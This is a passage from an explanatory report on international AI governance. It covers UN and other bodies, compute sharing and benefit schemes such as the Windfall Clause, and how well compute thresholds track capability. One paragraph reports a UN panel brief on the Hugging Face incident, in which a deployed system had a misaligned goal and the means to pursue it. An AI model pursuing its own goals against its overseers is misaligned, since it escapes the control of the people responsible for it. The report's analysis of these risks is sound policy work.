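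| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies and other groups taking part | Discussion only | First meeting scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founded by nine countries and the EU | None of its own; members share methods and run joint tests | Joint test of AI agents in July 2025; new name in December 2025 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Promotes cooperation; no announced power to inspect or punish | Founding agreement in July 2026 |

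The UN panel closely resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues described, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote that paper, now co-chairs the panel. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 over the objection of the US. In its preliminary report, the panel said that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late for governments to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

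Speed is a problem for the panel itself. Its July report found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). In the year between two annual reports, complexity would therefore grow:

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3-fold at the slower rate

2^(12/4) = 8-fold at the faster rate

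The panel also has far less research to draw on than the IPCC, which used 14,000 scientific papers for one recent assessment. Shorter briefs partly solve the problem of speed. The brief on the Hugging Face incident appeared about two months later. It found that a real system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to do so. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

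The UN's AI panel needs governments to trust it without letting them influence its findings. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance trust and independence. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thinks the panel's preliminary report already has a political slant because its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. That definition could weaken later policies if governments copy it, but the preliminary report also names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

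The network of safety institutes has more technical skill. Its members include the British and American institutes, which tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. Developers gave them access voluntarily, and the institutes couldn't have blocked the release. China was not a founding member. The network mostly tests and studies AI systems, and in December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

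China has meanwhile built its own organisation. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July. The countries include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The US is not a founding member. WAICO will be an independent organisation outside the UN and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

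President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to calls from the Global South, meaning mostly poorer countries outside the Western alliances. At the launch he promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO gives its members a say, but the US government and the leading American developers are absent from it. It could still become a standards organisation for its members. If it did, and the US and its allies kept to their own network, companies might face two sets of international standards.

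Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued, as MIRI did, that rapid progress may be politically possible only in a crisis. The summer's hacking incidents were apparently not a large enough crisis, since no international body gained the power to inspect a developer.

States can prepare for a larger crisis by agreeing on the response in advance. In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposes a treaty under which states would pause AI development once safety institutes found its risks unacceptable. States might agree to this more readily than to an immediate halt, because it would require little of them until the institutes made that finding. But the institutes belong to governments, and an American institute would have to make the finding under a president who opposes binding limits on AI.

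## The case for sharing compute and its benefits

Most of the proposals so far would restrict the use of compute. A country with few AI chips gives up little by accepting such limits today, but they may stop it from ever catching up. Supporters of sharing conclude that governance based only on restrictions will entrench whoever already holds the chips. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. States without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty's restrictions for the sake of global security, but the inequality it preserves has become more contentious over time.

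Leading countries and companies could share compute, access to finished models, or money. These options differ a good deal in cost and in how easily the giver can take them back.

### Who has AI compute

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) judge a country's position by how much AI compute is on its territory and which countries' companies own the data centres and supply the chips. They examined nine leading cloud providers from the US, China and Europe, which have about 70% of the world market. These providers had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, linked data centres, and 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The 132 were in only 33 countries, with 26 in the US, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. Nine of the countries had only chips suited to running models. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only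 one in Africa.

Most countries look weaker still on ownership and chips. Only the US, China and a few European countries had AI data centres on their own soil run by their own companies. Nearly every country depended on Nvidia for most of its chips. The count treats a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with 100,000, and it leaves out smaller local providers.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, looked at 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the US. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects meant for AI, the American share of investment was 56%. The researchers couldn't identify an operator for 36% of all the investment, so the American share of the part they could identify was:

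48 ÷ (100 − 36) = 75%

Domestic companies had 11% of the total and Chinese companies 5%, though public records probably understate China's share. A government can make legal demands of its own companies wherever they operate. The US government therefore has some influence over many data centres that other governments built or funded in the name of sovereignty.

The World Bank reports that in June 2025 low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's co-location capacity (data centres that rent out space for other companies' servers), while high-income countries had 77%. It also notes that compute is easy to trade across borders. A start-up in Malawi can rent chips in Ireland, and for many small countries that will be cheaper than building a data centre. This weakens any case for sharing that rests on every country needing its own chips. The case is stronger where people can't afford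 to rent chips, or where a foreign government could cut off their access.

### Public compute programmes

Several governments already share compute, mostly with their own citizens. The figures below for Europe, India and Canada come from official announcements in 2024 and 2025.

| Programme | Scale | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | $35 million over five years for an operations centre; partners supply the computing | US-based researchers at universities, non-profits and public agencies; start-ups with federal grants | Monthly allocation rounds |
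| EuroHPC AI Factories (EU) | 19 sites selected by October 2025 | European start-ups, small companies and researchers | Free for eligible start-ups and small companies, in tiers by chip-hours |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips in late 2025; roughly $1.2 billion over five years for the whole mission | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | Subsidised price of about ₹65 ($0.75) per chip-hour |
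| Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | Up to C$2 billion, including C$705 million for a public supercomputer | Canadian researchers and companies | Existing public allocation system; a separate fund helps small companies buy compute |

NAIRR began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot that linked researchers with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) is now making it permanent (GovExec, 2026). The pilot supported more than 400 research teams, according to Granted's *Complete Guide to NSF AI Funding 2026*. The $35 million pays the San Diego Supercomputer Center and its partners to run the programme. Their tasks, according to NSF, are to coordinate the providers, combine their resources and operate a national portal. The chips still come from federal supercomputers and company donations, so the programme's size depends on what the providers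 choose to give. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years.

Canada's supercomputer will have one team to build and operate the machine and another to train and advise its users, according to the *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026). Training and advice matter because chips are of little use to people who don't know how to program them.

These programmes are small by the standards of frontier developers. If every Indian chip were as fast as an H100, the whole pool would equal about 2% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. It could complete the example training run of 25 million chip-hours in about 27 days, but only if nobody else used it and someone could link chips spread among several companies. The European programme's "fast lane" offers up to 50,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of that run. Such an allocation is useful for adapting an existing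 model to Estonian or training a small scientific model.

Someone also has to ration shared compute. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares it to a fishery or an irrigation system, because an hour that one team uses is unavailable to everyone else. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities which managed such resources for centuries usually had clear membership rules, monitoring, and penalties that rose with the offence, and let users help change the rules. The public compute programmes have clear membership rules, but officials, computing centres and expert reviewers make most of the decisions.

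India is the only lower-middle-income country in the table. Dennis and colleagues warn that national schemes may reinforce the gap between countries because rich countries run most of the schemes. They suggest an international pool, or subsidies for developers in poorer countries to rent cloud computing. Renting needs no large purchase, and the donor can increase, reduce or end the subsidy at any time. In 2024 the Biden administration launched a partnership with companies that pledged $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries. At $2 per chip-hour, the $100 million would buy two of the example training runs.

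### Access to models

Most people don't need to train a model to benefit from one. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. That is at least 21% of the average annual income in a low-income country, which is at most $1,145. Companies can charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, although some customers in rich countries will disguise their location to get the lower price. OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper plan, first in India, at ₹399 (about $4.50) a month.

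A subsidy could go further, and it might be surprisingly cheap. Suppose a donor paid for a billion people to use a thousand tokens a day each on the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section, which needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token:

10^12 tokens × 8 × 10^11 FLOP = 8 × 10^23 FLOP a day

An H100 at the usual rate performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the donor would need about 23,000 of them. At $2 an hour each, they would cost about $400 million a year, or 40 cents a person. The true cost would be several times higher, because demand has peaks and chips run less efficiently when they serve users. A thousand tokens is only a page or two of text, and an AI agent that works all day can use a million. If each person used that many a day, the bill would be $400 billion a year.

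Such subsidies have precedents. Donors buy vaccines for poorer countries through Gavi, an international alliance, and the Export-Import Bank of the United States finances foreign purchases of American technology. But the bank approved only about $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

Dennis and colleagues admit that subsidies may prove unnecessary. Prices per token have fallen quickly, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open-weight models. But lower prices don't help people who are offline. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Spending on cables, phone towers and electricity would therefore help more people than further cuts to token prices, and it carries few safety risks.

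### Profit sharing and the Windfall Clause

Money is the most flexible thing to share, since recipients can spend it on AI or on something they need more. The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to donate part of any extremely large future profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest rates that work like income tax bands. The bands depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. If gross world product is $120 trillion, they look like this:

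| Share of gross world product | Annual profit | Rate on profit within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing, and few companies in any industry have ever earned more than $120 billion in a year. At $200 billion it would owe 1% of the last $80 billion, or $0.8 billion. At $2 trillion it would owe:

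(1% × $1,080 billion) + (20% × $800 billion) = $170.8 billion

That is 8.5% of its profit, and about $21 for each person in the world.

The clause takes effect only at such high earnings because companies are more likely to sign a promise that will probably cost them nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but they put the expected cost in 2019 at only about $650 million. This low expected cost also supports their view that the clause is legal, because American courts judge a corporate donation by what the directors could expect when they approved it.

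The promise gets much more expensive as large profits come closer. Suppose a company now sees an even chance of owing $488 billion every year, starting in ten years. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is:

0.5 × ($488 billion ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1.1^9 ≈ $1 trillion

Few boards would sign that, so the best time for a Windfall Clause may already have passed. OpenAI once made a similar commitment, capping its investors' returns and promising the excess to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead.

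Profit sharing might also make AI development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which every company has pledged part of the prize. The winner keeps less, so each company has less reason to neglect safety to win. With the bands above, however, a company that earned $2 trillion would still keep more than 90% of it, so the pledge would probably do little to discourage companies from neglecting safety.

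An alternative is to tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may be better overall, but a clause needs only a company's consent and could pay people in other countries. Governments rarely send much tax revenue abroad. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. It would start paying much earlier than the Windfall Clause. If the fund owned 5% of a company that made $100 billion in profit and paid half of that in dividends, it would receive $2.5 billion, while the Windfall Clause would require no payment at that profit level. But someone has to pay for the shares, and a fast-growing company may pay no dividends for years.

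*Democratising AI* (2023) gives a different reason for sharing profits, which is that AI companies train their models on centuries of other people's writing and art. If the money is compensation, perhaps it should go to everyone, but there are several ways to divide it. Splitting $170.8 billion equally among the 193 UN member states would give each state $885 million, or nearly $90,000 per resident in Tuvalu and about 60 cents per resident in India. Dividing it per person, or giving it to the poorest first, would be fairer, but donors would still have to decide whether to trust governments with the money or pay people directly.

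### Safety rules in return for access

Sharing can also be part of a bargain in which countries accept safety rules in return for compute, models or money. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. Members of an AI version would agree to develop AI safely and keep high-risk models away from non-members. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), sharing may also appeal to leading countries that want more of the world market.

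Whether a country accepts depends on what it could achieve alone. Suppose it could spend $6 billion on its own frontier programme, with a 10% chance of gaining $100 billion. The expected gain is:

(0.1 × $100 billion) − $6 billion = $4 billion

Suppose a country expects to gain $4 billion from its own AI programme, and leading countries offer it access to compute worth $8 billion if it gives that programme up. It should accept as long as it thinks they are more than 50% likely to keep their word. A country with no realistic programme of its own would accept much less, so the bargain is easiest with countries that were never going to build dangerous AI. It is harder with countries such as France or the United Arab Emirates, whose companies are trying to reach the frontier, and a rival as strong as China would probably want much more than subsidised access.

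Draft treaties contain little about sharing benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) covers benefits in a single sentence, which commits states to collaborate "in good-faith" on distributing them. A government that had to give up large training runs immediately might reasonably ask for a more definite commitment in return.

### Misuse, broken promises and dependence

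The most serious objection to sharing compute is that it can spread dangerous capabilities. The chips that train a crop-disease model can also train one that helps with cyberattacks, and a wider group of developers is harder to supervise. Sharing can also intensify a race, because a country that had given up on catching up may decide to compete once it has better technology.

Supporters reply that donors can choose what to share. A company can serve a model through its own computers without releasing the parameters, and a cloud provider can check what kind of work its customers are doing. Narrow tools for medicine or farming carry less risk than general models, and giving money spreads capability only indirectly. These are sensible precautions, but most of them work because the provider can refuse service, and recipients worry about depending on a provider that can do that.

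An episode in June 2026 showed that they have reason to worry. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. The order didn't specify the national security concern, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Commerce Department later lifted the controls without explaining them, and Anthropic restored access around 1 July, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). Although the interruption lasted less than three weeks, a hospital or tax office that had built its work around one of these models would have lost it without notice. A promise from Anthropic could not have prevented that.

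TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* says that whoever controls such a hub can see what passes through it and cut users off. A leading country could also restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* predicts that benefit sharing, on its current course, will reinforce the dominance of the US and China.

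Companies now sell "sovereign" AI services to governments that want to avoid this dependence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give customers more control over their data and computing, but often only change the form of their dependence. For example, a government that moves its records from an American cloud to a national data centre that uses Nvidia chips still needs Nvidia for the next generation of chips.

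Full independence isn't realistic for most countries, since even the US relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make its chips. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others, uses several suppliers and insists on technical standards that make it easy to switch. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries without a complete AI industry pool enough compute to serve as a backup. Even a pool smaller than OpenAI's fleet would make a threat to cut off access much less frightening if it could run a good open-weight model for essential services. The drawback is that a donor couldn't run safety checks on a pool it didn't control, so each side would have to accept some risk from the other.

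### Do existing controls widen the gap?

A lack of money, electricity and internet connections limits poor countries' access to compute more than controls do. Legal duties in Europe and the US begin at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, which few developers in poorer countries approach. The AI Diffusion Rule's cap of roughly 50,000 H100s for most countries was more than India's whole public programme, and far more than any low-income country was likely to buy. The cap could have held back countries like India and Malaysia, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

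The export rule of November 2026 is more likely to widen the gap for middle-income countries such as Brazil and Malaysia, because it makes building data centres there easier for American companies than for local ones. By Hawkins and colleagues' measures, a country could gain compute on its territory but fall behind on ownership. Brazil is a particular concern because it was the only country in South America with AI chips from the large cloud providers.

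Export controls may help some buyers a little, since chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to others. Most of those chips will probably go to the largest cloud companies, which can pay the most.

A strict international cap would have a much larger effect than any of these rules. Under MIRI's draft treaty, every country could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a larger one. The countries that already own most of the chips would still own them, and a country that had trained nothing before the halt would have to rely on other countries' models until the halt ended. A guaranteed right to use those models would be a small burden on their owners compared with the cap itself, and it would give poorer countries a reason to sign.

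## Does compute still track capability?

All of these policies, including those that would share compute, assume that more compute means more capable AI, but some depend on this more than others. Export controls and limits on research compute need only a tendency for developers with more chips to get ahead of those with fewer. A legal threshold works only if the most dangerous models are among those with the largest training runs. A fixed cap such as MIRI's depends on the assumption most, because a given number of FLOP has to produce roughly the same capability next year as it does now. The evidence that developers with more chips tend to get ahead is quite good, but fixed numbers of FLOP have become less reliable guides to capability over time.

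### The evidence for the link

The best evidence is the scaling law. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

error ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is error that training cannot remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Other researchers later corrected the constants but kept the form of the equation. For the example model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives an error of 1.82. Ten times the compute, divided evenly between a bigger model and more text, gives about 1.78. That is only 2% lower, though it removes 29% of the error above 1.69.

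Small changes in a model's average prediction error, also called log-perplexity, can go with large changes in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own measurements of this error. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the mathematical model's to a choice between 2.1. The curve was fairly smooth, but nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

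There is less direct evidence about today's leading models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the best language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, but it covered an earlier generation, and developers have since become secretive about the size of their training runs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three American developers with the largest compute fleets at the end of 2025, make the models that usually rank highest. Anthropic has the smallest fleet of the three but has recently led on some measures, so compute seems to matter more for competing at the frontier than for leading it.

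### Better algorithms and data

With better algorithms and data, a developer can reach the same performance with fewer operations, for instance by filtering out useless text or changing the design of the network. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips had also become cheaper.

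For language models, a common estimate is the one Scher and colleagues use, a threefold fall in the compute needed each year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then need, in three years:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below both main legal thresholds (10^26 FLOP in California and New York, and 10^25 FLOP in the EU). The training run would drop below the EU's threshold after about 2.1 years. At the rental price used earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If performance per dollar also doubles every two years, the same capability would cost about $1.8 million in three years.

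The threefold rate is uncertain. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using a representative public training recipe and dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they can be multiplied:

12 × 3.7 ≈ 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year

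At this slower rate, the same capability would still take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in three years, which is above the EU threshold. But the largest runs in the experiment used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than a 10^26 run. Patel and Han think that better designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones.

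The newest evidence suggests that progress has sped up. METR analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute should make the error fall ever more slowly, because each tenfold increase removes a similar share of the error that remains.

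This doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. The error depends on both the size of a run and its efficiency, and the graph doesn't separate them. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a duller explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research and spare compute at once. The older data fit this well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model of 2026, the average fall is only about 0.04 a year:

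(0.91 − 0.76) ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.043

The measurements are also in doubt, because the test sample is small and, during the period, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that either problem explains the whole jump. Even a one-off jump is awkward for regulators, because a threshold they review once a year can go out of date within months.

### Distillation from stronger models

In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a smaller "student" to imitate them. The student learns from worked solutions, which takes much less compute than discovering them by trial and error.

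In January 2025, DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model reported that the company had trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions that R1 had helped to generate. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, that version solved 47%.

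The extra training was tiny. If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

Training the base model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the student was well below the EU threshold even counting both stages. The law firm Fenwick describes this loophole in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* and notes that the AI Act lets regulators use benchmarks as well as compute to classify a model.

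Distillation spreads capabilities from an existing teacher model to a student model, so somebody still has to pay to develop the first model with a given capability. Distillation is therefore a much bigger problem for a policy meant to keep a capability scarce than for one meant to monitor where new capabilities appear.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming and the training algorithm reinforces whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If the scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, that 22-point difference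 is nearly three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew 90% faster after April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI drove that acceleration, and that Anthropic had a similar, roughly twofold speed-up only in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up may have been the same improvement arriving later, a simpler explanation than AI agents speeding up research.

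Reinforcement learning is a problem mainly for rules that count only pretraining compute. The EU and California also count compute from later training, so a developer can't get under their thresholds by moving compute out of pretraining and into later stages.

Extra inference is harder to deal with because no threshold in current law counts it. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times. Suppose it solves a hard problem on 2% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer. With 100 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is:

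1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If each attempt uses 50,000 tokens, the 400-billion-parameter model needs 4 × 10^18 FLOP for all 100, which takes under three hours on one H100 and costs about $6. Someone who wants one dangerous answer can easily afford that, but a company that wants a million answers at that price would pay about $6 million. Using more compute at inference therefore weakens the case for training thresholds but makes chips more valuable.

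Spending more compute on inference works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics or hacking. Few people can check a pathogen design as easily. The gains also level off. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, doubts that anyone could make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute on a GPT-4-level model without substantial further research. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training FLOP when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with heavy inference. These figures are illustrative, and the real trade-off probably varies a great deal between tasks.

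Models may also differ in how much they gain from writing more. METR hypothesized on 5 December that this might explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss broke its trend while broader capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Training across many sites

Training a model across many sites takes the same number of FLOP as training it at one, but it weakens the link between capability and a large, visible cluster. This matters for any rule that relies on finding such a cluster.

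The difficulty in splitting a run has always been communication. The chips normally have to combine their corrections after every training step. For the example model, each exchange is about 800 gigabytes, which takes 64 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second. A step itself takes about six seconds if the developer uses batches of 16 million tokens, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. But in a method that DeepMind published in 2023, each site takes 500 steps on its own before it exchanges anything:

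64 ÷ (500 × 6) ≈ 2% extra time

The saving has a drawback, because the separate copies drift apart and the model may learn a little less from each step. Public runs have also been small. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens by machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/600 of the example run. It shows that the method works, but not that anyone could secretly train a frontier model with it. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* treats decentralized training as another reason to give up thresholds, which seems premature for duties that depend on a developer's total FLOP.

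### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how these effects combine, since their developers mostly have less compute than the leaders and can learn from the leaders' models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Epoch AI and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) have made similar estimates, as has an older analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*

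| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average on its index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can do, from METR data | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

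The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate the capability of open-weight models, perhaps because developers tune their models to do well on them. On new or private tasks, the real lag may be closer to a year than to three months.

Better algorithms alone probably can't explain a lag of four months. Suppose a follower's training runs are 3.5 times smaller than the leader's, the ratio Parrack used for the total compute of an American and a Chinese developer. If efficiency triples each year, the follower should need this long to catch up:

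log(3.5) ÷ log(3) ≈ 1.14 years, or about 14 months

Either distillation makes up much of the difference, or efficiency is improving faster than threefold a year, or the followers' training runs are larger than you would expect from their fleets. Outsiders can't tell which without better data. In any case, if a safeguard applies only to the leading closed models, someone will publish a comparable model without it in less than a year, and perhaps in only a few months.

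### Hooker's critique and a reply

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is changing quickly and researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of threshold, and that the laws define FLOP too loosely, which lets developers manipulate the count.

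Some of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon with 180 billion, for example. But parameters are only half of the compute formula. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion:

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

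The better model had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. Hooker's other example, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters but was trained on so few tokens that it used less compute than Llama 3 8B. These comparisons are strong evidence against judging a model by its parameter count, but weaker evidence against judging it by its training compute.

The best reply to Hooker is in an earlier paper by Pilz and colleagues, who distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The "access effect" lets more people reach a given level of performance, while the "performance effect" lets everyone get more from the same budget, including the developers with the largest budgets. Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25. If efficiency triples, they get the performance that previously required 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The follower has improved, but the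 leader still has ten times as much effective compute and will probably discover new capabilities first. Leaders also tend to increase their spending faster and keep their best algorithms secret, both of which widen the gap. Interconnects AI similarly describes open models in 2025 as in "perpetual catch-up" with closed models that keep unlocking new tasks.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this reply. In some fields, such as reading handwritten digits, performance reaches a ceiling and followers catch up. Specialised models can be dangerous even when trained with very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

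The reply also makes a stronger case for using thresholds to identify the leading developers than for using them to limit danger. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is no less dangerous because another company has a better one. The better model may help with defence, but in biology the attacker may have the advantage. So a regulator that wants early warning should follow Pilz and colleagues and watch the largest developers, but one that wants to keep a particular capability out of circulation has to answer Hooker's objection, because its compute threshold will soon be wrong.

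### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

The obvious remedy is to revise the threshold, but it is unclear whether to raise or lower it. Training runs are growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. A regulator with limited staff would want to raise the threshold. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given dangerous capability, which is a reason to lower it.

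The two aims soon require very different thresholds. Suppose the EU raised its threshold in line with the compute used in the largest training runs, which Heim and Koessler estimate grows fourfold a year. After three years the threshold would be 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 170 times the 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP that would by then be enough to reach the capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Hooker proposes a threshold set each year at a percentile of the models released. This would also keep the workload manageable, but it has the same problem, and the release of many small models would change which ones it covered. The AI Act lets the Commission update its threshold but has no automatic formula, as Ansari notes.

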